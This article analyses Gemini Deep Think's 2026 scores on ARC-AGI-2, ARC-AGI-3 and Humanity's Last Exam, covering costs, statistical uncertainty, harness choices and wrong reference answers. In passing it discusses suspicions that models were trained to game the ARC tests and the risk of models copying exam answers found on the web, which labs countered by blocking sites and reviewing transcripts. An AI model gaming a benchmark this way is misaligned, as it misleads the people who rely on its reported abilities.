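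The upgrade's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger than this uncertainty. Opus scored 68.8%, with a standard error of 4.2 points, which puts the upgrade 15.8 points ahead. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 3.3² + 4.2², or about 5.4 points, so the lead is nearly three standard errors. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would appear about three times in a thousand. Google's choice of reasoning setting for Opus made little difference. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Opus scored 69.2% at its "high" setting, 0.4 points higher.

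The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is less clear. The 7.5-point difference is about one and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. However, both systems took the same tasks, so the result also depends on how far their successes overlapped. If Deep Think solved every task the plain model solved and nine more, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 0.4%. If it solved fifteen tasks that the plain model missed but missed six that the plain model solved, the probability is about 8%. The size of Deep Think's own contribution on this test is therefore uncertain. The 46-point gain from the new model is about eight standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

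Deep Think's 84.6% was 0.4 percentage points below 85%, the score ARC Prize set as the target for its main prize in 2025. That difference is far too small to be meaningful. Measuring a success rate near 85% with a standard error of 0.2 points would require more than 32,000 puzzles.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers a $150,000 bonus in 2026 to the first eligible entry that reaches 85%, and ARC Prize intends to carry the bonus over to 2027 if nobody wins it. Deep Think couldn't have won the bonus even with a higher score, because the target applies to the private set and entrants must publish their code and run it offline on limited hardware. The 2025 terms in *ARC Prize 2025* also limited spending to about $2.50 per task.

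Commercial models have since passed 85% many times. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the February score. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. The standard error at that level is about two points, so the test can no longer reliably rank the best models.

### What the run cost

The February run cost $13.62 per task, or about $1,630 for all 120. ARC Prize reports costs next to scores because it wants to give credit for finding the rule efficiently, and a brute-force search with unlimited time and money could solve any of the puzzles.

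ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, not from what a company spends on computing. This was harder for Deep Think because neither version was generally available through the API when ARC Prize tested it. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mention an unreleased model whose costs were provisionally estimated from Gemini 3 Pro's prices. That description fits the first Gemini 3 Deep Think, and the $13.62 may be a similar estimate. In that case, the real price of the run would be higher if Google charged more per token for Deep Think than for its standard model.

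The table compares the upgrade with other systems tested on the semi-private set between November 2025 and February 2026. The last column is the cost per task multiplied by 120.

| System | Score (%) | Cost per task | Cost of 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1 | $0.81 | $97 |
| First Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1 | about $77 | about $9,200 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9 | $1.90 | $228 |
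| Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | about $31 | about $3,700 |
| Johan Land's system | 72.9 | $38.99 | $4,679 |
| February upgrade | 84.6 | $13.62 | $1,634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | $0.96 | $115 |

The first Gemini 3 Deep Think came close to ARC Prize's limit of $10,000, or about $83 per task. Three months later, the upgrade solved nearly twice as much of the test for less than a fifth of the cost. Even if the prices are only estimates, a difference that large suggests the newer system used far less computation on each puzzle.

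The upgrade also beat the best system outsiders had built around commercial models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes that system, which generates candidate answers in different ways and then has a model judge them. Its score of 72.9% was the highest verified when ARC Prize announced it on 3 February 2026. Nine days later, Deep Think scored almost 12 points more at about a third of the cost.

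ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at $17 per task, slightly more than Deep Think's cost, but this includes the fees it paid people for coming to the test. ARC Prize thought people could probably do the work for $2 to $5 per task, well below Deep Think's cost.

On the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the upgrade scored 96.0% at $7.17 per task. The semi-private set has 100 tasks, so the standard error is about two points. Chollet and colleagues report that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the same set in late 2024, at an estimated $20,000 per task. Deep Think made a third as many errors and cost less than a two-thousandth as much per task.

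By then, however, ARC-AGI-1 was a weaker test. Entrants in the 2020 contest had collectively solved 49% of its private tasks, mostly by brute-force search. Two people who tried those tasks before any contest scored 97% and 98%, which left little room to distinguish a strong AI system from a capable person.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96 per task on ARC-AGI-2 and was far better value than the upgraded Deep Think. Deep Think cost about 14 times as much and earned nine more marks. The extra cost across the whole test was about $1,520, or roughly $170 per additional mark.

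## What the ARC-AGI-2 score shows about reasoning on new problems

François Chollet based the ARC tests on the distinction between having a skill and being able to learn one. He argued, in a remark Willison quoted in February 2024, that memorisation works well for automating known tasks and that a system needs intelligence only to adapt to something new. A model that has read thousands of worked solutions to one kind of problem may solve another of that kind but still do poorly on problems nobody has written about.

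ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples in order to test that efficiency.

According to The Decoder, Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first is recognising similarity from measurable features, which deep learning does well. The second is finding a rule or structure that things share even when they look different, which the ARC puzzles are meant to test. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claimed that large-scale training had stopped producing gains in true generalisation, and called for tests of how well systems infer rules and explore unfamiliar environments.

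On this account, the February score is evidence that Deep Think can work out rules it has not seen before, but it isn't evidence of AGI. ARC Prize (2025) quotes Chollet as saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize could still create such tasks in March 2026, about six weeks after the upgrade, when it released a new test on which no frontier model it had verified reached 1%.

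### The colour names

The main doubt about the score is whether the puzzles were unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize raised this doubt in December 2025, after verifying the first Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received each grid as rows of digits, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The ARC puzzles use those same colours for 3 and 6.

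This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because even with the list of ten colours, a model guessing which digit stood for which would get both digits right only about once in 90 tries. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data is well represented in the underlying model, which had recognised the puzzles from the shape of the data.

That conclusion seems right, but a model could learn the colour code without seeing a hidden task, or even a solved one, because many papers and programs written about the public training tasks list it. The line also comes from a single piece of reasoning, so we can't tell from it how many points the familiarity added.

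It also predates the February upgrade, which runs on a different base model. But the newer model probably contains at least as much information about such a widely discussed test.

### The overfitting argument

Overfitting normally means a model has memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. Hidden test tasks guard against that, but ARC Prize thinks reasoning models have made a subtler kind possible. If the public and hidden tasks are similar enough, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on both without being as good at other kinds of problem. ARC Prize believed this was happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". It didn't know how much the effect had raised scores.

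Such a model would still have to reason. It would recognise an ARC puzzle and know which ideas the designers like to use, such as holes, symmetry, frames and objects that move until they hit something. It would then have to find the combination that fits the examples. That is a real ability, and ARC Prize credited reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle new problems. But a solver who knows the designers' habits has far fewer rules to consider than one who has never seen the format.

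Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, had rejected the charge of deliberate cheating a month earlier. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC AGI results* (2025), he argued that a team trying to game ARC-AGI-2 would also have gamed ARC-AGI-1, but Gemini 3 still made obvious mistakes on the older test. He also saw nothing in Google's conduct to suggest cheating.

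His argument was reasonable in November 2025 but doesn't apply to the upgrade, which scored 96.0% on ARC-AGI-1. He also considered only intent. A company can train on ARC-like material without aiming at the test, by collecting text from the web or by generating puzzles to improve general reasoning.

Older contest results are better evidence against the overfitting argument. The ARChitects, who had the top score in the 2024 competition, built their system specifically for this format. Chollet and colleagues list it at 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The system that won the 2020 contest fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. Both systems had the full benefit of familiarity with the format, but it helped very little on the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

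But specialised systems have improved since then. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples, and solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. They then combined it with the system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard.

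These small systems have little or none of a language model's general knowledge. A system can therefore score around 30% without anything resembling general intelligence, and the same score from a commercial model would be weak evidence of it. The February upgrade scored 84.6%, far higher than the small systems had.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

If ARC-AGI-2 measures a general ability, models of similar overall strength should get similar scores. Chinese models have offered a partial check, because many match the best American ones on well-known mathematics and science tests.

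Models from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai trailed on ARC-AGI-2 for most of 2026. ARC Prize lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 60.4% on 16 July, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. In August, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 61.3% and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 65.8%. All three were about 19 to 24 points below Deep Think's February score. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up on the older ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 94.5%.

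These models may have learned the popular tests better than they have learned to reason, a weakness that shows up on hidden puzzles. If so, the test works as intended, and Deep Think's score reflects a real strength. Alternatively, American companies may have practised more on puzzles of this kind. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC results in their models' documentation during 2025, so each had a commercial reason to do well.

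*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of another Chinese model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives some support to the first reading. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2. On GPQA Diamond, the public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 36 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test. In PortBench, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, so practice on coloured grids can't explain that gap.

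PortBench may be harder than the public programming test, and harder tests often widen the gaps between models' scores, so the comparison isn't clean. Companies outside China have also scored around 60%. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 60.4% in July, the same as Kimi K3, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% in September. By mid-October, DeepSeek had reached 78.1% with an update to V4.1 Flash, which had scored 72.9% five weeks earlier. A gain that quick could come from better reasoning or from more practice, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

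### The 2026 contest

Apart from overfitting, a sceptic could suspect that the actual questions had leaked to Deep Think, because Google's servers had already handled the semi-private tasks. The annual Kaggle contest avoids this problem by using a separate private set.

After OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, ARC Prize promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep the contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. The best entry of 2025 reached 24.03%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and the four teams shared the $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the score and reports that Chen won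 the contest's first Grand Prize.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading systems, which runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, as a coding agent that can write programs, run them and read the results. Several agents work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, and each writes and tests a program for the puzzle's rule. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

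The procedure resembles the refinement loops of 2025, and much of the work went into making it fit the contest's hardware. Entrants had four Nvidia L4 graphics cards for twelve hours. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model's 176 billion parameters take up about 352 gigabytes, while the four cards hold 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts", the sub-networks that handle only some of the tokens, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes. The compressed model was then trained further to imitate the original, to limit the loss of quality.

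Speed was the other constraint. A smaller model, trained on records of the agents' earlier work, drafted the next few tokens for the large model to check, which was faster than having the large model write every token itself. Frieder also changed the server software so that an agent could run a program and continue without reprocessing its whole history. One of the final entries used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together.

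The system's best score was 87.22%, but that is from the public leaderboard, which entrants could see during the contest. Teams can keep whichever version does best there, so the scores tend to be inflated. Chen's 91.25% on the private set doesn't have this problem.

The contest showed that a model can score this high without having seen the questions, so a leak is much less necessary to explain high scores. Systems that nobody could have trained on the private tasks solved about nine in ten of them. Ten months earlier, Deep Think had solved a little over eight in ten tasks from a set that ARC Prize had matched in difficulty. This doesn't prove that Google's run was free of leaked questions.

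The same result makes overfitting harder to dismiss. Contest entrants worked only on ARC puzzles, and within a year they raised the best private score from 24% to 91%. The hidden tasks did not prevent this, because they are the same kind of puzzle as the public ones. Better open models must account for part of the rise, but a system can now score 85% or more without being good at unfamiliar problems in general. Unlike the contest entries, Deep Think is a general tool that also does well in mathematics and science, which is better evidence of general reasoning than the puzzle score alone.

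### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changes the format enough to test whether the ability carries over. It has 135 hand-made games, which a player must learn by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the actions do, what the objects are or how to win. The solver has to gather evidence by choosing what to try, whereas ARC-AGI-2 supplies all the evidence in its examples.

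ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline, so a system that wins but takes many more actions can still score badly. The standard is demanding for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

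The best verified model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and analyzed 160 of their games to explain the low scores. Most often, a model identified what an action did but failed to work out from it how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the pattern in the corner.

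Stored knowledge sometimes misled the models. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. Opus completed the opening level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the mistake into the next level and never recovered. These are failures at exactly what Chollet set out to measure, and a system can avoid all of them on ARC-AGI-2 because it never has to act there.

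A model can score about as well as Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 and still do poorly in unfamiliar environments, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. By July, the GPT-5.6 family had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the February upgrade's 84.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A large gap remained in November, when Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

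Progress after that was very fast. The table gives verified percentage scores on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. Its two columns correspond to two harnesses (the software around a model during a test) that ARC Prize now uses.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | — |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | — |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | — |
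| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

### The harness dispute

The second column exists because OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI's researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest part.

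OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. But Opus 5 played the unpublished games, which seem to be harder than the public ones GPT-5.6 Sol played. With the same harness on both sets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the unpublished ones. If the new settings raised both scores by the same proportion, it would have scored about 22% on the unpublished games, so OpenAI hadn't shown that its model was better.

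Chollet accepted much of the criticism. He told critics that a harness is off limits if it was built for the benchmark or includes knowledge of the benchmark's format. He considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs, even though different companies' models then run under different conditions.

ARC Prize has since published scores from both its standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter at a cost of about $19,000, compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at about $26,000.

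The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead with adapters. Faisal describes the standard harness as the way to compare companies like for like. It gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions suit a model that writes good notes for itself. Gemini 4 Argon lost almost 48 points without its adapter and Fable 5.2 lost about 16, so the standard score partly measures note-taking.

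The adapter score is probably the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people who set the baseline could remember their thinking from the previous move, and customers use the models with the adapter's settings on. The standard score is more useful for ranking models under equal conditions.

Scores from harnesses written for the games are harder to interpret, because the harness can supply part of the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. They reported 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a game scored below 80, they replayed it with the model at a higher setting and kept the better result, which raises the total. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model in a more general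 framework with a short set of instructions for the games.

Both teams could study the public games, so success on them may not carry over to other games. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prize-winner in the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3 warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard results. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 85% or more with no change to the model, which means it could already do most of the individual steps. People had to give it a reliable memory and make it test its theories routinely.

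Two months later, GPT-6 Astra needed much less of that help. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model did by itself roughly what Schema had made its predecessor do. ARC Prize had predicted in December 2025 that methods from external harnesses would end up inside commercial systems.

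Offline systems improved quickly too. Tufa Labs led the contest at the end of June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The team found that its handcrafted tools made the model worse, and that better base models helped more. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. In Frieder's entry, the agents test ideas in short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts. In the system from the paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors, which won the contest's paper prize, a model similarly gets the complete history of a game and can search it with code.

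Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring were thus partly due to failures of memory, which ARC-AGI-2 hardly tests because a whole puzzle fits on a page. The early results therefore reflect less badly on puzzle-solving models than they first seemed to. But the mistakes ARC Prize documented in May, such as confusing a new game with Breakout, were also failures of reasoning, and models with high ARC-AGI-2 scores continued to do badly on ARC-AGI-3's games for months.

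### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The ARC-AGI-2 contest has ended permanently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, had announced that 2026 would be the contest's final year. With adapters, scores on the games are also close to the maximum, about eight months after the games' release.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

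As evidence from outside their own tests, the organisers have also cited OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think this work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including exploration, planning and memory. Later models did the work, so it is not evidence for the February upgrade, but it makes it harder to argue that progress on these tests reflects only practice at puzzles.

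## The 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult academic questions with short, settled answers. It requires a great deal of outside knowledge, unlike the ARC puzzles, which require almost none. The February upgrade answered 48.4% of the questions correctly without tools, and 53.4% when it could search the web and run code.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI companies, created the exam because leading models had scored above 90% on older academic tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first described it in January 2025. A year later, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

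### How the exam was made

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam first tested each submitted question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were leading models at the time. They also tested questions without images on two more OpenAI models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts to submit a question produced about 13,000 that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the question writers improve them, and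 the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones.

This filter guaranteed low initial scores. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, and the organisers warned against reading much into small changes near zero. Models released after the exam scored higher, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6% and GPT-5 at 25.3%. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The February 2026 upgrade scored 48.4% without tools, just short of that mark.

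Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a miscellaneous group make up 9% each, chemistry 7%, and engineering 4%. About 14% of the questions include an image. Just under a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer.

One published question is about a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. It describes where the bone sits in the tendon of a tail muscle, then asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. Someone who has never read about the anatomy is unlikely to reach the answer by reasoning alone.

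Other questions depend much more on reasoning. One from computer science defines a random process on a graph, a network of points joined by edges. The process starts on one edge, then repeatedly keeps one end and moves the other to a random neighbouring point. The solver has to say for which graphs the process always ends up equally likely to be on any edge, in either direction. Anyone who knows basic probability theory can work this out from the definition. The answer is connected graphs that are not bipartite, meaning their points can't be split into two groups with every edge running between the groups.

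A model taking the exam gives an explanation, an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The organisers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to judge the answers. They instructed it to compare each answer with the reference answer, allowing small numerical differences, and not to solve the problem itself or argue for another answer. This keeps the marking consistent, but a model that rightly disagrees with a wrong reference answer gets no credit.

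Google computed Deep Think's scores itself. Google DeepMind says it used Gemini to grade the physics and chemistry olympiads but doesn't say how it graded Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the exam's answers are short enough that a different grader probably wouldn't change the score much.

### What search and code add

The table shows percentage scores with and without tools. The upgrade's score without tools was 7.4 points higher than the first Gemini 3 Deep Think's.

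| Model | No tools | Search and code | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| February upgrade | 48.4 | 53.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| First Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 |

With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Without tools, the upgrade leads Opus 4.6 by 8.4 points, or about six standard errors, which is far too large to be luck. With tools, the lead is 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

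With tools, Opus 4.6 recovered a net total of about 22% of the questions it had failed without them, compared with about 10% for the upgrade. The most likely explanation is that the upgrade already knew, or could work out, much of what Opus had to look up or calculate. Its lead without tools would then consist mostly of questions that a search engine or a short program can help with. On the exam as a whole, the upgrade showed no clear advantage in reasoning once both models had tools.

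The comparison can't completely separate knowledge from reasoning. Running code helps with calculation, and two-fifths of the exam is mathematics, so some of Opus's gain may come from better calculation rather than from looking up facts. Google and Anthropic also ran their own models with their own search tools and limits, so better search software could have closed part of the gap. For someone with web access, though, the scores give no reason to choose the upgraded Deep Think over Opus 4.6 for questions like these.

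Deep Think scores 4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, a gap of nearly three standard errors, but its 2-point lead with tools could easily be due to chance.

Longer reasoning may also have limits on this exam. The organisers sorted the answers of several 2025 models by length and found that accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. But models tend to write more when a question is harder, so the longest answers may have been less accurate because of the harder questions rather than the extra reasoning.

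### The blocked websites

The exam's questions and answers are public on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. A model with a search tool could look up a question, find the dataset and copy the answer. Google therefore blocked a list of websites that might contain the exam's questions or answers when it ran its search tests. Google DeepMind names Hugging Face as one of the blocked sites but hasn't published the rest of the list.

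Such a list can easily miss copies. The *Nature* paper includes sample questions and is available from at least one university archive as well as the journal. Critics of the exam have also discussed individual questions and their answers online.

Anthropic added a second check when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's method, the company blocked known sources both in search results and when the model opened a page. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged any answer that seemed to come from a source about the exam, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Google DeepMind describes no such review for Deep Think.

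The upgrade scored 48.4% without web access, so finding answers online can't explain much of that score. Contamination of the training data is the larger uncertainty, because the questions had been public for about a year when Google released the upgrade.

### Wrong and disputed answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used its agent Crow and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

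One of the questions FutureHouse criticised asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element that scientists have made only a few atoms of. Predictions suggest it would be a solid, and papers on Earth's noble gases don't count it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

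Ríos traces the errors to how the organisers selected questions. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and nearly all of these passed. They would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to human reviewers, raising the error rate from 5% to about 27%.

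Human review was not designed to catch all of these. Phan and colleagues didn't require reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, Scale AI offered bounties to people who found serious errors, and the organisers removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had also audited the exam before its release. They recruited students from leading American universities to check two samples of 200 questions, and used the first round to find and fix common problems. Organisers, question authors and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. After FutureHouse's criticism, they ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions in response. The review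 found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and the organisers' therefore comes from how they count disagreements.

The organisers gave three reasons for using several reviewers. A reviewer may not know of an old paper that settles the answer. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which may not be in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for proof may reject that option unfairly.

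The first reason is persuasive. The second is hard to reconcile with the organisers' claim that every answer is unambiguous and easy to verify, because outsiders can't check an unpublished result. Question writers also have a prize and co-authorship at stake, so letting them defend their questions may lower the disagreement rate.

A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked the whole exam using experts' reviews and repeated attempts by several leading models (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or left uncertain were wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, and others fixed formatting.

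One error they corrected was in a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and a second accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a drafted token if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because different graphics-card routines introduce small numerical differences. But the probability of accepting each token depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. For identical models that ratio is 1, so the correct acceptance rate is exactly 100%.

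Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 39.0% to 46.8%, and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives an estimate of the share of questions that had changed, which is about 26% for most of the models, including these three.

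Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding on corrections, though they say that human experts made the final decisions. Some new reference answers may therefore be mistakes that several models share. The revision shows no sign of favouring Alibaba's own products, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, about the same as its rivals.

The upgraded Deep Think was not tested on the corrected exam. If its score rose as much as Gemini 3 Pro's, it would be about 56%. The three models above stayed in the same order, so the errors seem to lower all the models' scores more than they distort the ranking.

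### How errors limit the score

If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a perfect solver gets all of those questions marked wrong and can score at most

1 − *e*.

The organisers' disagreement rate of 15.4% would put the ceiling at 84.6%, which matches the upgrade's ARC-AGI-2 score only by coincidence. If all the changes behind the 26% estimate had corrected wrong answers, the ceiling would be 74%. The true ceiling could be higher, because experts can dispute a correct answer and some of Alibaba's changes were minor, or lower, because there may be more errors among the 689 questions Alibaba couldn't settle.

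The same calculation gives a rough estimate of Deep Think's accuracy on the sound questions. With 15.4% of the official answers wrong, 84.6% of the questions are sound. If Deep Think earned all its marks on those, it solved 48.4/84.6, or about 57% of them. That estimate is slightly too high, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as a question's author and gets a mark for it. If Deep Think matched one in ten of the wrong answers, its accuracy on the sound questions would be about 55%.

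Errors also shrink the gaps between models. Under the same assumptions, the upgrade's 8.4-point lead over Opus 4.6 without tools would be about 10 points on the sound questions alone.

### Whether Deep Think knows when it is wrong

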